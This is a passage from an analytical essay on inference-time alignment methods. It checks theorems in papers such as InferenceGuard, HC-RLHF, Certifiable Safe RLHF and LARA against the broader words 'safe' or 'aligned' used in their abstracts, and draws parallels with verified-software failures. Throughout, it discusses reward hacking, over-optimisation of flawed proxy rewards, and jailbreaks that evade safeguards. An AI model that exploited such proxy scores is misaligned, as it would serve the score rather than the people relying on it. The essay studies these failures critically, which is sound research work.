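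Small tests scored by a judge model are also noisy. Huang and colleagues compared their two methods on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and only five repetitions, and found no statistically significant difference. With one comparison per prompt, a win rate near 50% on 128 prompts has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, excluding any error by the judge.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, used GPT-4 to judge a method that changes the reward before steering. In its basic form, the method gives every response above a threshold the same reward B and every response below it zero. The threshold is the average original reward of the model steered this way, which the method estimates from reference samples. In practice, a smooth curve replaces the step. Capping the reward at B limits how much a few extreme scores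 can influence the model.

Averaged across settings, the method's win–tie rate against each baseline was above 66%. This rate counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would reach 66% if they tied on 32% of the comparisons. The average reward also rose, but an increase in the reward that a method optimises is weak evidence that it produced what people wanted. The method changes both the shape and the strength of the reward, not the accuracy of sampling, and a judged win rate can't be used to determine which of the two changes helped.

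A cap also gives limited protection when the original score is wrong. The earlier example of good, mediocre and flawed responses shows this for the sharp version, with the proxy as the original reward. While B/β is below 3.89, the good and flawed responses both lie above the threshold, and the average intended reward rises to 0.96. Just past 3.89, the threshold exceeds the good response's score, so only the flawed response earns the reward and the average drops to 0.34. The smooth version would make this drop more gradual.

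Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, report better robustness to reward hacking. Their method inserts a few tokens, chosen using the reward model's gradients, at points where the language model is uncertain about the next token. This changes which responses the model generates as well as how the reward is applied to them, so a gain over best-of-N can come from better candidates even if the reward is as exploitable as before.

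### Is faithful sampling a protection?

A defender of sampler guarantees could object that the target contains a safeguard. The exponential tilt includes the reference model, so if a sampler stays close to the tilt, its outputs can't be arbitrarily far from ordinary text, as they could be if it simply maximised the reward.

How strongly the mathematics supports this depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. At β = 1 this factor is 2.7, which is a real restriction. At β = 0.05, the value Geuter and colleagues used, it is about 485 million.

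The experiments support the objection when β is moderate and stays fixed. QAlign kept improving with computation where best-of-N declined, using the same reward and reference models. Faria and Smith set β without looking at correct answers, so that the chain would accept about half of its proposals on 128 GSM8K training examples, and kept that value for the other benchmarks. A fixed target prevents someone from unknowingly strengthening the tilt by adding computation. I think this is a practical advantage of faithful sampling, even though voting contributed much of QAlign's accuracy.

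In these experiments, accurate sampling stops helping when the tilt is too strong or the proxy reward is too poor. Best-of-Poisson closely approximated the exponential tilt, but its true reward still collapsed. On ScienceQA, sampling was exact, but when the proxies were no better than guessing, the best non-negative weight was zero. With a positive weight, an exact sampler would have followed a useless or misleading signal.

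Even where staying near the reference model helps, the protection comes from that model's influence on the output rather than from the sampler's accuracy. An inaccurate sampler that errs towards the reference model increases that influence. Testing this properly would mean varying β and the sampling error separately, with one reward model, and measuring both the distance from the target and the intended reward. ScienceQA would suit such a test because the target is computable. The closest existing evidence comes from Golowich and colleagues' ten mathematics problems, where guides further from the target often led to more correct answers.

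Staying close to the reference model also doesn't help when that model is itself the problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a political question to which the reference model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1, and the reward matches these values exactly. At β = 1, a perfect sampler still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time. Lowering β to 0.25 would make the answer neutral 86% of the time, but when the reward is flawed, lowering β also leads to over-optimisation.

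## How alignment papers word their guarantees

Alignment papers often sum up a theorem in one word, such as "safe", "aligned" or "optimal". The body of the paper defines the word mathematically, but a reader who stops at the abstract will probably take it in its everyday sense. The gap between the two senses depends on what the theorem bounds and who supplies the scores it uses.

The table below lists nine hand-picked papers. Each presents a theorem about a method for steering or testing generative models, and several share authors or build on the same earlier work. They show what kinds of wording exist, but not how common each kind is.

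Three of the nine are Rohatgi and colleagues' paper on VGB, Geuter and colleagues' on Guided Speculative Inference, and Huang and colleagues' on best-of-N and pessimism. Four of the others build on Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Safe RLHF learns two scores from people's comparisons of responses: a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, where a higher cost is worse. It then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The six new papers are:

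- Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, present InferenceGuard, which searches for responses that stay within a cost budget.
- Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF and call the result HC-RLHF.
- Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change both the cost model and the penalty for exceeding the limit.
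- Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply Safe RLHF's trade-off while a fixed model generates text. Their method is called LARA.
- Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully.
- Madhow, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment*, speed up rejection sampling for diffusion models, which generate an output by refining noise in steps.

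| Paper | Word in title or abstract | What the theorem bounds | Source of the score | Scorer in the tests | Where a main condition appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | "Almost surely safe" | Total cost of each response, under an optimal policy | Learned cost model | Same cost model | Theorem 2 |
| Chittepu and colleagues (HC-RLHF) | "High-confidence safety guarantees" | Chance of returning a model whose average cost is too high | Learned cost model | Same cost model; GPT judge | Theory section |
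| Pandit and colleagues | "Certifiable" | Average cost at an optimum | Classifier trained on human labels | Same classifier; human experts | Method section |
| Chittepu and colleagues (LARA) | "Safe"; "heuristic" | Error in the weight given to cost | Learned cost model | Separate learned models; GPT judge | Abstract |
| Nazeri and colleagues | "Sound" safety bounds | Probability of output labelled harmful, for one prompt | Any yes-or-no labeller | Same labeller | Abstract and problem statement |
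| Madhow and colleagues | "Ideal aligned model" | Total variation distance from a tilted distribution | Any bounded reward | Same reward | Introduction; impact statement |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | "Imperfect process verifiers" | Total variation distance from the tilted distribution | Any score for finished responses | Mostly the same score | Theorem 4.1 and Remark 4.2 |
| Geuter and colleagues | "Alignment" | KL divergence from the tilted distribution | Supplied reward | Answer keys | Theorem |
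| Huang and colleagues | "Optimality" | Shortfall in intended reward | Learned reward models | Mostly answer keys | The proxy's error is part of the bound |

Only Huang and colleagues bound the loss of intended reward in terms of the proxy's error. The other papers' guarantees apply to a score or label, and the reader has to judge separately whether that score or label measures what people care about.

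### "Almost surely safe"

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues write that their approach makes language models give safe responses "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one". They define a response as safe if its total cost does not exceed a budget. A cost function gives each new token a cost of zero or more, and the total discounts the costs of later tokens.

This requirement is stricter than a limit on the average cost. Suppose the limit is 10, and nine in ten of a model's responses have a cost of 0 while the rest have a cost of 60. The average cost is 6, so the model meets an average limit of 10 even though one response in ten is far over it. Ji and colleagues' definition rules this model out, but the constraints in Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, LARA and Certifiable Safe RLHF allow it.

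The algorithm tracks the remaining budget as it generates, and the objective adds an infinite penalty once nothing remains. A policy (a rule for choosing tokens) that exceeds the budget with any positive probability therefore has an infinite expected cost. So an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exceeds the budget with probability zero, which proves Theorem 2.

A computer program needs a finite penalty n. Define task loss as the negative of helpfulness, shifted so that it is never below zero, and suppose some policy never overspends and has an average task loss of M. An optimal policy's average task loss plus penalties is then at most M. If it overspends with probability p, its average penalty is at least pn (ignoring discounting), so p is at most M/n. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, p is at most 1%. One way to read "a probability approaching one" is that the chance of overspending shrinks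 toward zero as the penalty grows.

InferenceGuard samples several candidate blocks of text from the reference model, keeps the ones that score best, and continues from there, rather than computing an optimal policy. When costs are available only for complete responses, a small trained network, the critic, predicts whether an unfinished response will end within budget. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on responses that the base model wrote by itself, five for each training prompt. The critic therefore estimates how the base model would finish a response, and an optimal policy might finish it differently.

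The search also depends on the base model proposing an acceptable response. If one response in twenty stays within budget, 32 independent draws will all exceed the budget 19% of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover how many samples the search needs. When every candidate fails, InferenceGuard changes the sampling to avoid tokens that appeared in failed attempts. This helps in practice but has no bound.

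The paper tests the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with a budget of 10. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, 100% did. About one in eleven Alpaca-7B responses was therefore unsafe by the paper's definition. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search only approximates the policy that the theorem describes.

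The search and the test both used a learned cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so the safety rates measure how well InferenceGuard controls that model's score. If the cost model gives a harmful response a low cost, both the search and the test count it as safe. A useless answer can also count as safe. ARGS, one of the methods Ji and colleagues compared with theirs, stayed within budget largely by writing very short answers, and they criticized it for its low reward.

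The abstract states the optimality condition briefly, mentioning formal guarantees "upon solving the MDP", the mathematical problem whose solution is the optimal policy. A specialist would notice this. But in the conclusion, Ji and colleagues say that InferenceGuard itself ensures almost surely safe responses, which attributes the optimal policy's property to the approximate search. They add that they have not yet analysed whether the guarantee holds under jailbreaking, where users craft prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

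### A safe model that gives harmful responses

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF "will not return an unsafe solution" more often than a rate the user chooses. They call a solution, meaning a trained model, unsafe if its average learned cost over prompts and responses is above a threshold. The guarantee limits how often training returns such a model, but it doesn't limit how often the returned model gives a harmful response.

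The procedure splits the available prompts into two parts. It trains a candidate model on one part, using a deliberately strict version of the cost limit so that the candidate is likely to pass the later test. On the other part, it generates responses, scores them with the cost model and calculates

upper bound = mean cost + t · s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a failure rate of 10% and thousands of prompts, t is about 1.28. If the upper bound is at or below the threshold, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

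If a model's responses have a cost of −5 nine times out of ten and +20 otherwise, the mean cost is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the number that Chittepu and colleagues used, the upper bound on the mean is about −2.35. This is well below the threshold of zero, so the model passes, although the cost model used in the test classes one response in ten as harmful.

HC-RLHF's training data also don't determine where zero, the safety threshold, falls on the cost scale. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms and trains only on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons determine costs only up to a constant, so adding 3 to every cost would fit the data equally well. In the example, this would raise the mean from −2.5 to 0.5, and the same model would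 fail, although the theorem would hold in both cases.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so a procedure that always returned it would satisfy the theorem. This convention is reasonable because refusing to certify a model does no harm. Chittepu and colleagues leave the next step to the practitioner, who might go back to the base model. If so, the theorem provides no information about the model people end up using.

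The theory section gives two conditions. The first is that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which the t-test requires. This is a good approximation for large samples unless the costs have very extreme values, and an appendix gives an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality that needs only bounded costs. The second, more important condition is that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. Chittepu and colleagues state that this can fail, for example when users rephrase requests to evade detection, and that the guarantee then weakens.

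The HC-RLHF paper checks its theorem with 30 runs on a small model, at an allowed failure rate of 10%. None of the 30 returned models was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, so the result only just supports the claim. In a separate test with one run at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Both tests measured safety with the learned cost model.

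Results from a different scorer, a GPT judge, give some evidence about harm more broadly. On 100 unseen prompts, the judge preferred HC-RLHF's response for harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29% of the time, with ties on the rest. This is encouraging, but it compares two methods, so we can infer little from it about the absolute rate of harm.

### What "certifiable" refers to

Pandit and colleagues maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit d, or zero if the cost is within the limit. They prove that if λ is at least R/ε, where R bounds the size of the reward, an optimal solution has an average cost of at most d + ε and at least as much reward as the best policy that keeps the average cost within d.

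The argument takes two lines. Compare the optimal solution with a policy that stays within the limit. The penalty that the optimal solution pays can't be larger than the extra reward it gains, and if rewards lie between 0 and R, that gain is at most R. So the excess cost is at most R/λ, which is no more than ε. (If rewards can be as low as −R, the gain can be twice as large, and the same argument allows an excess of 2ε.)

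In the introduction, Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for meeting the constraint only on average across training iterations, and they call guarantees for each instance essential against jailbreaks. Their own theorem doesn't provide such guarantees. They state in the method section that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They also write that their algorithm doesn't use R and that they choose a moderate λ by experiment. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to the optimum of an idealised problem, and the trained model need not have the guaranteed properties.

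Their experiments, on the other hand, include something that most of these papers lack, a direct comparison between the cost model and people. They trained the cost model as a classifier on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It then checked responses to 1,000 random prompts, and human experts reviewed the ones it passed:

| Responses from | Checked by | Passed as safe | Of those, unsafe according to experts |
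|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Its own cost model | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF's cost model | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |

The new cost model mainly improves on Safe RLHF's by passing many more acceptable responses. Safe RLHF's cost model often flags responses for words such as "dangerous", even when the response is a refusal. But experts consider about the same share of each model's passed responses unsafe. Even with a perfect guarantee that every response passes the new cost model, roughly one response in sixteen here would have been unsafe by the experts' judgment.

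The experts also used a standard specific to the project. Pandit and colleagues label any response that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. Someone who wants a model to answer legitimate chemistry questions might use a different standard, and would then find a different error rate.

### Bounds for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a given model, with fixed sampling settings, produces harmful output in response to one fixed prompt. Output counts as harmful if an oracle labels it so. In this literature, an oracle is anything that gives a yes-or-no label on request, such as a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

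Random sampling gives an upper bound on this probability. If n independent responses contain no harmful ones, the standard Clopper-Pearson method gives, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

With 12 clean responses, the sampling bound on the rate of harmful responses is 26%, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,700. The bound reflects how little a few clean responses show, but it requires many samples when harm is rare.

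The paper's new result is a lower bound on the overall probability of harm. The bound is the sum of the probabilities that the language model gives to different token sequences the oracle labels harmful. A program can calculate each of these probabilities exactly. "Sound" in the title means that the bound is valid however the sequences were found and involves no statistical confidence level.

The calculation also counts unfinished responses. If the oracle labels a partial response harmful, the total includes the probability of every response that begins that way. This requires that nothing the model writes later can make the response harmless. Formal verification defines safety properties the same way. For example, a robot's later movements can't undo a collision. Language fits this definition less well, because a response might quote a dangerous claim in its first sentence and refute it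 in the second.

In three of the experiments, the oracle counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. This rule can flag a warning that mentions one of the terms and miss harmful advice that uses none of them. The theorem holds whether the oracle is this rule or a careful human moderator.

A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a model is capable of harmful output, but not that it is safe. In one setting of the first experiment, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the sampling-based upper bound was 0.26, so the true probability could be anywhere from negligible to about one in four. Across four experiments with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million.

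Nazeri and colleagues present their work as a framework for safety certification, which may suggest that it certifies a model as safe. But they conclude from their experiments that the harmful samples show the model cannot be certified. They specify in the abstract that the bounds are for a given prompt, and they leave distributions of prompts to future work. Someone who reads the whole abstract would understand this scope, but might still expect the bounds to show that the model is safe.

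### The "ideal aligned model"

In their abstract, Madhow and colleagues state guarantees "to the ideal aligned model", which is the tilted distribution for whatever reward the user supplies. "Ideal" here means that the distribution maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty.

One of their experiments uses "aligned" in a sense far from its everyday meaning. The pretrained model generates points in the plane, mostly around (5, 0) and occasionally around (−5, 0). The reward is 1 if the horizontal coordinate is below −7 and 0 otherwise, so the ideal aligned model puts more of its points to the left of −7. Nobody has an interest in where the points land, but the experiment is a sensible test of a sampling algorithm because the target is known.

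The guarantee has two parts because the algorithm uses estimates of the value function. The first bound limits the distance between the algorithm's output and the distribution that these estimates define. The second limits the distance between that distribution and the true tilted distribution, and it multiplies the error in the value estimates by e^(2B)/2, where B is the largest possible reward divided by the temperature. For a maximum reward of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, this factor is about 240 million, so the estimates would have to be extremely accurate for the bound to be informative.

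In the experiment with points in the plane, the new sampler closely matched exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates, using 5.5 proposals per step instead of 69. Madhow and colleagues point out that both methods were still noticeably off the true target, the ideal aligned model, because the value estimates were inaccurate. The sampler therefore closely matched only an estimate of that model.

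They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A, B and C, and the reward gave a third of a point for each correct letter. At a temperature of 0.1, the share of fully correct stories rose from 52% to 82%. Exact rejection sampling did about as well but needed eight times as many proposals. Because the reward matches the letter instruction exactly, the test is good evidence of efficiency but doesn't show what happens when the reward is flawed.

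In their impact statement, Madhow and colleagues warn that poorly specified rewards can lead to pathological outputs, and that their method could amplify rare harmful behaviour because it is good at reaching outputs the pretrained model seldom produces. The warning is clear and accurate, but it comes after the conclusion, whereas the phrase "ideal aligned model" is in the abstract.

### Plainer wording, and what it leaves out

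Some papers' titles describe the calculation rather than a desirable quality. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi ask whether a sampler reaches the tilted distribution. Zhao and colleagues' title refers to probabilistic inference. Neither title is likely to make readers believe that the outputs are safe.

LARA has "Safe" in its title. In the abstract, Chittepu and colleagues connect the result to a limit on average cost for methods that rank complete responses, but for methods that steer one token at a time, they call it a "heuristic rather than an exact constrained-policy guarantee".

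LARA combines a helpfulness reward r and a cost c into a single score, r − λc, so a larger λ gives more weight to avoiding harm. The optimal policy for a given λ is the exponential tilt by this score, and its average cost never rises as λ increases. A simple search on a set of calibration prompts can therefore find the λ at which the average cost meets its limit. The paper's finite-sample theorem bounds the error in the estimated λ, not how often the model gives harmful answers.

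Even this bound is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ between 0 and 2, and β = 1, one of its terms is about 82,000/√K, where K is the number of sampled responses per calibration prompt. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 670 billion responses per prompt. The bound shows that the estimate improves with more data, but in practice the evidence that LARA finds a good λ comes from experiments.

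The abstract's wording about complete responses is also a little too strong. It gives best-of-N as an example, but the theory finds the correct λ for the exponential tilt, and best-of-N draws from a different distribution. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability. One has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on average cost is 0.6 and β is 1. The correct λ is 0.59, which makes the exponential tilt return the costly response 60% of the time. Best-of-4 with the same λ returns it whenever it appears among the four draws, which is 94% of the time, so the average cost is 0.94, well over the limit.

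In Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, the calibrated λ met the limit for both main models, and a smaller λ did not. This is useful evidence for those models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the result.

Chittepu and colleagues also scored 1,024 responses with separate learned models and with GPT-4o-mini. As λ varied, best-of-N's harmlessness scores changed a lot under the learned models but hardly changed under GPT-4o-mini. They argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the learned cost models respond to features of the text that GPT-4o-mini doesn't rate as harmful, and only human ratings could distinguish between these explanations.

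### What the authors can reasonably expect of readers

Most of the theorems in this set are conditional, which is reasonable because a proof has to start from assumptions. A theorem about an optimal policy can also be a good guide to designing an algorithm that approximates one. For example, Ji and colleagues use their theory as a basis for tracking the remaining budget in the algorithm's state. This seems to have helped in practice, since InferenceGuard had higher safety rates than the baselines.

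Reinforcement learning researchers have long called a policy safe if it satisfies a cost constraint. HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, and researchers who work on these algorithms conventionally call a solution safe or fair when a chosen performance measure is at or below zero. Experts in these fields know that the constraint could concern anything from a robot's speed to a classifier's error rate. The papers define their terms, usually within the first few pages, and several mention a learned cost model in the abstract.

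But the papers also invite a broader reading. Ji and colleagues introduce their work with biased and harmful responses, and their impact statement mentions healthcare, education and legal systems. Chittepu and colleagues open both of their papers with medical consultation and legal reasoning. A reader who has just read about medical advice will naturally connect "safe" with patients, although the theorem concerns the average output of a cost model with a few billion parameters. The introductions create this impression by using the same word for a practical concern and a technical result side by side, though no single sentence in them is false.

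This criticism applies to some papers more than others. In their conclusion, Ji and colleagues credit an algorithm with a property that the theorem proves only for an optimal policy, and their test shows that the algorithm lacks this property with Alpaca-7B. Pandit and colleagues call a method certifiable, although the certificate doesn't cover how they train it. HC-RLHF's claim is accurate once the reader knows what "solution" and "unsafe" mean, and LARA's abstract already states its main limitation.

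### Overstatement in machine learning papers

Concern about this kind of wording predates current alignment research. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (2018) described "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress rather than to clarify. They objected, for example, to theorems that lend authority to an empirical paper without supporting its main claim. They cited the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm. It included a convergence proof for convex problems, although Adam is mainly used to train neural networks, which is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong.

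Their essay argued from examples and didn't measure how common the problem was. It also applies only partly to the alignment papers. The theorems about cost budgets and tilted distributions are relevant to the methods they accompany, and the main difficulty is that the papers describe them in broader terms than the mathematics supports.

More recently, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to measure exaggeration in 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Bold language may simply reflect strong results, so they tried to hold the results constant. For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results, then used them to write 30 new abstracts in the styles of 30 invented or famous authors, from very cautious to very assertive. Another language model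 compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one with the stronger claims. They used these roughly 250,000 comparisons to calculate a score for each original abstract.

The scores rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to authors' use of language models for writing. Part of their evidence is that, among papers from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores also showed more signs of such use. But authors who want to make bold claims may also be keener to use writing assistants, which could explain part of the correlation. Papers with a more visionary style also later received more citations and media attention, even after the analysis controlled for peer reviewers' evaluations.

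The measurements seem fairly stable. When Qiu and colleagues split the 30 styles into two random halves and scored the papers with each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. They also compared the automatic judgements with 420 judgements from 42 people and report high agreement. Still, a high score means only that an abstract makes broader claims than other abstracts one could write about the same results, not that any claim is false. The researchers also did not examine whether words such as "safe" match the theorems behind them.

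Another approach is to check one common claim against data. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined the claim that a model is "state of the art", which often rests on the highest average score across a set of tasks. Oh took up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. For every pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

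- Its average lead had to be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its lead had to survive the removal of any 20% of the tasks.

In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one test. On one leaderboard that Oh studied in detail, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, the ones people are most likely to make the claim about. Adding more tasks didn't reduce the failures on that leaderboard.

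A model can have the higher average and still fail all three. Suppose model A loses to model B by one point on nine tasks and beats it by 20 points on a tenth. A's average is 1.1 points higher, but A wins only 10% of the tasks, its lead is 0.17 standard deviations, and the lead disappears if the tenth task is removed. Anyone who used A for the other nine tasks would be surprised to hear it called the better model. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but on the leaderboard Oh examined in detail, more than 30% of comparisons still failed when any one of them was relaxed.

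Neither study covers guarantees, so neither can show how often alignment papers overstate them. Qiu and colleagues' results do suggest that authors have an incentive to choose the stronger word, since stronger framing goes with more attention. Oh's leaderboards have the same weakness as a limit on average cost, because both summarise many cases in one number, and a good average can hide poor results in the cases that matter most to a particular user.

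## Real systems that met their specification and what followed

Software engineers were proving programs correct long before anyone sampled from a language model, and they have recorded how those programs behaved in use. In several cases, a system met its specification and still failed because the specification rested on a false assumption or left something out.

### Assumptions about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how this can happen in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). They distinguish three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for students. A requirement describes the world as the customer would like it to be. Domain knowledge describes how the world is whatever the machine does. A specification describes what the machine must do, using only things that the machine can sense or control. Jackson (1997), in *The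 meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R.

E stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The software can't observe the car's position directly, but it can read a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The specification is to switch off the motor at that moment. The car normally rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let it rise 12 inches, it halts 3.75 inches too high, even though the software has met its specification.

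Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes an accident of this kind. Reverse thrust should work when, and only when, an aircraft is moving on the runway. Software can't sense "moving on the runway", so a standard specification enables reverse thrust only while sensors detect that the wheels are turning. This meets the requirement as long as the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook counts the lack of reverse thrust as a major cause among several.

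Assumptions can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook gives the example of a password lock that works well in an office but fails in a care home, where residents share passwords because they can't remember them.

### The same scheme for a sampler

| | Aircraft | Reward-guided sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (R) | Reverse thrust works on the runway and nowhere else | Responses do what people want |
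| Specification (S) | Enable reverse thrust only while the wheel sensors pulse | Responses follow the tilted distribution for r̂ |
| Assumptions (E) | The wheels turn exactly when the aircraft moves on the runway | r̂ scores responses as r* would |

A sampler guarantee establishes that the algorithm satisfies S. Deriving R also requires an assumption about the reward, as in the earlier tanh bound. If r̂ is within ε of r* on every response (E) and the sampler is within δ of its target (S), then the sampler's output distribution is within δ + tanh(ε/2β) of the intended one (R). The argument is valid, but nobody can check E on every response the model could write.

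A sampler's specification can cover the prompt, the response and the score, because the program has access to them, but not whether someone who asks about Australia ends up believing that its capital is Sydney.

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) applies Zave and Jackson's argument to AI-produced engineering work, distinguishing the soundness of a checker from the fidelity of the formal statement it checks. In one trial, an AI-written program for designing a wing spar, the wing's main beam, passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. A later calculation gave favourable stress values, but Tan's rules, fixed in advance, also required evidence that these values would hold on a finer calculation grid. That evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria went to engineers for judgement instead of passing automatically.

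### Faults around a correct core

Even the claim that a program meets its specification depends on assumptions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers, which have to stay consistent when messages go missing or, in some cases, when a computer crashes. The researchers read the code, reordered and duplicated the systems' network messages, and simulated incomplete disk writes and operating-system errors. They found 16 bugs:

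| System | In the specification | In the verification tools | In the shim layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of the request arrived. Another bug made Verdi delete its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server.

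Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the computers coordinate, in more than eight months of searching. They found many known protocol bugs in unverified systems, even mature ones. The proofs therefore seem to have worked very well for the part they covered. The study looked at only three research prototypes, so its bug counts are weak evidence about verified software in general.

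The specification bug in IronFleet is the closest to a misspecified reward. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that counts votes should not count the duplicate. IronFleet's code removed duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. When they reported this, the developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not understand the correctness property to include handling each request exactly once, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Both groups agreed about what the proof covered, so their disagreement was over what users would expect from it.

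A sampler has a shim layer too. Many systems that serve language models discard unlikely tokens before they reach the sampler, to avoid odd text. The model in use then differs from the reference model in the theorem, so the sampler samples correctly from a different target.

The developers of the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core for high-security uses, publish their assumptions in detail. *seL4*, their article in *Communications of the ACM*, reported a machine-checked proof that the C code matches an abstract specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The developers say that later proofs cover the binary program that the processor runs, so users no longer need to trust the compiler or linker. Faults may remain in the handwritten assembly, boot code and cache-management code, which the developers have reviewed by hand.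 They say they made these assumptions because their resources were limited, and that further proofs could in theory remove them.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists physical conditions: nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it runs within its operating limits. On another page, seL4 warns that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. June Andronick, who works on the project, told an audience in 2022 that people use the word "verified" for very different things. In her slides, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, the weakest example is a proof that a program never divides by zero. The strongest is a proof that every possible behaviour matches the specification. She also separates a property's strength from its distance to reality, which depends on the assumptions.

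### Where a check is close to the purpose

Some purposes are much easier to write down. Suppose a program needs an invoice date from an email, in the form 2026-12-05. A grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed, can check the format without error. If the sampler gives failing responses zero weight and all passing ones equal weight, its target is the reference model restricted to responses that pass. The share of good responses is then

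P(good | pass) = P(good and pass) / P(pass).

If every good response passes the check, the share of good responses among those that pass can't be lower than the reference model's share, because it equals P(good) divided by a probability of at most 1. For example, suppose the model writes the right date in the right format 20% of the time and any date in that format 30% of the time. If the check tests only the format, an exact sampler raises the share of good responses from 20% to 67%, and the remaining third are well-formed but wrong dates. A check that only good responses could pass would raise the share to 100%. A check that rejects some good responses can lower the share, and one that rejects all of them reduces it to zero.

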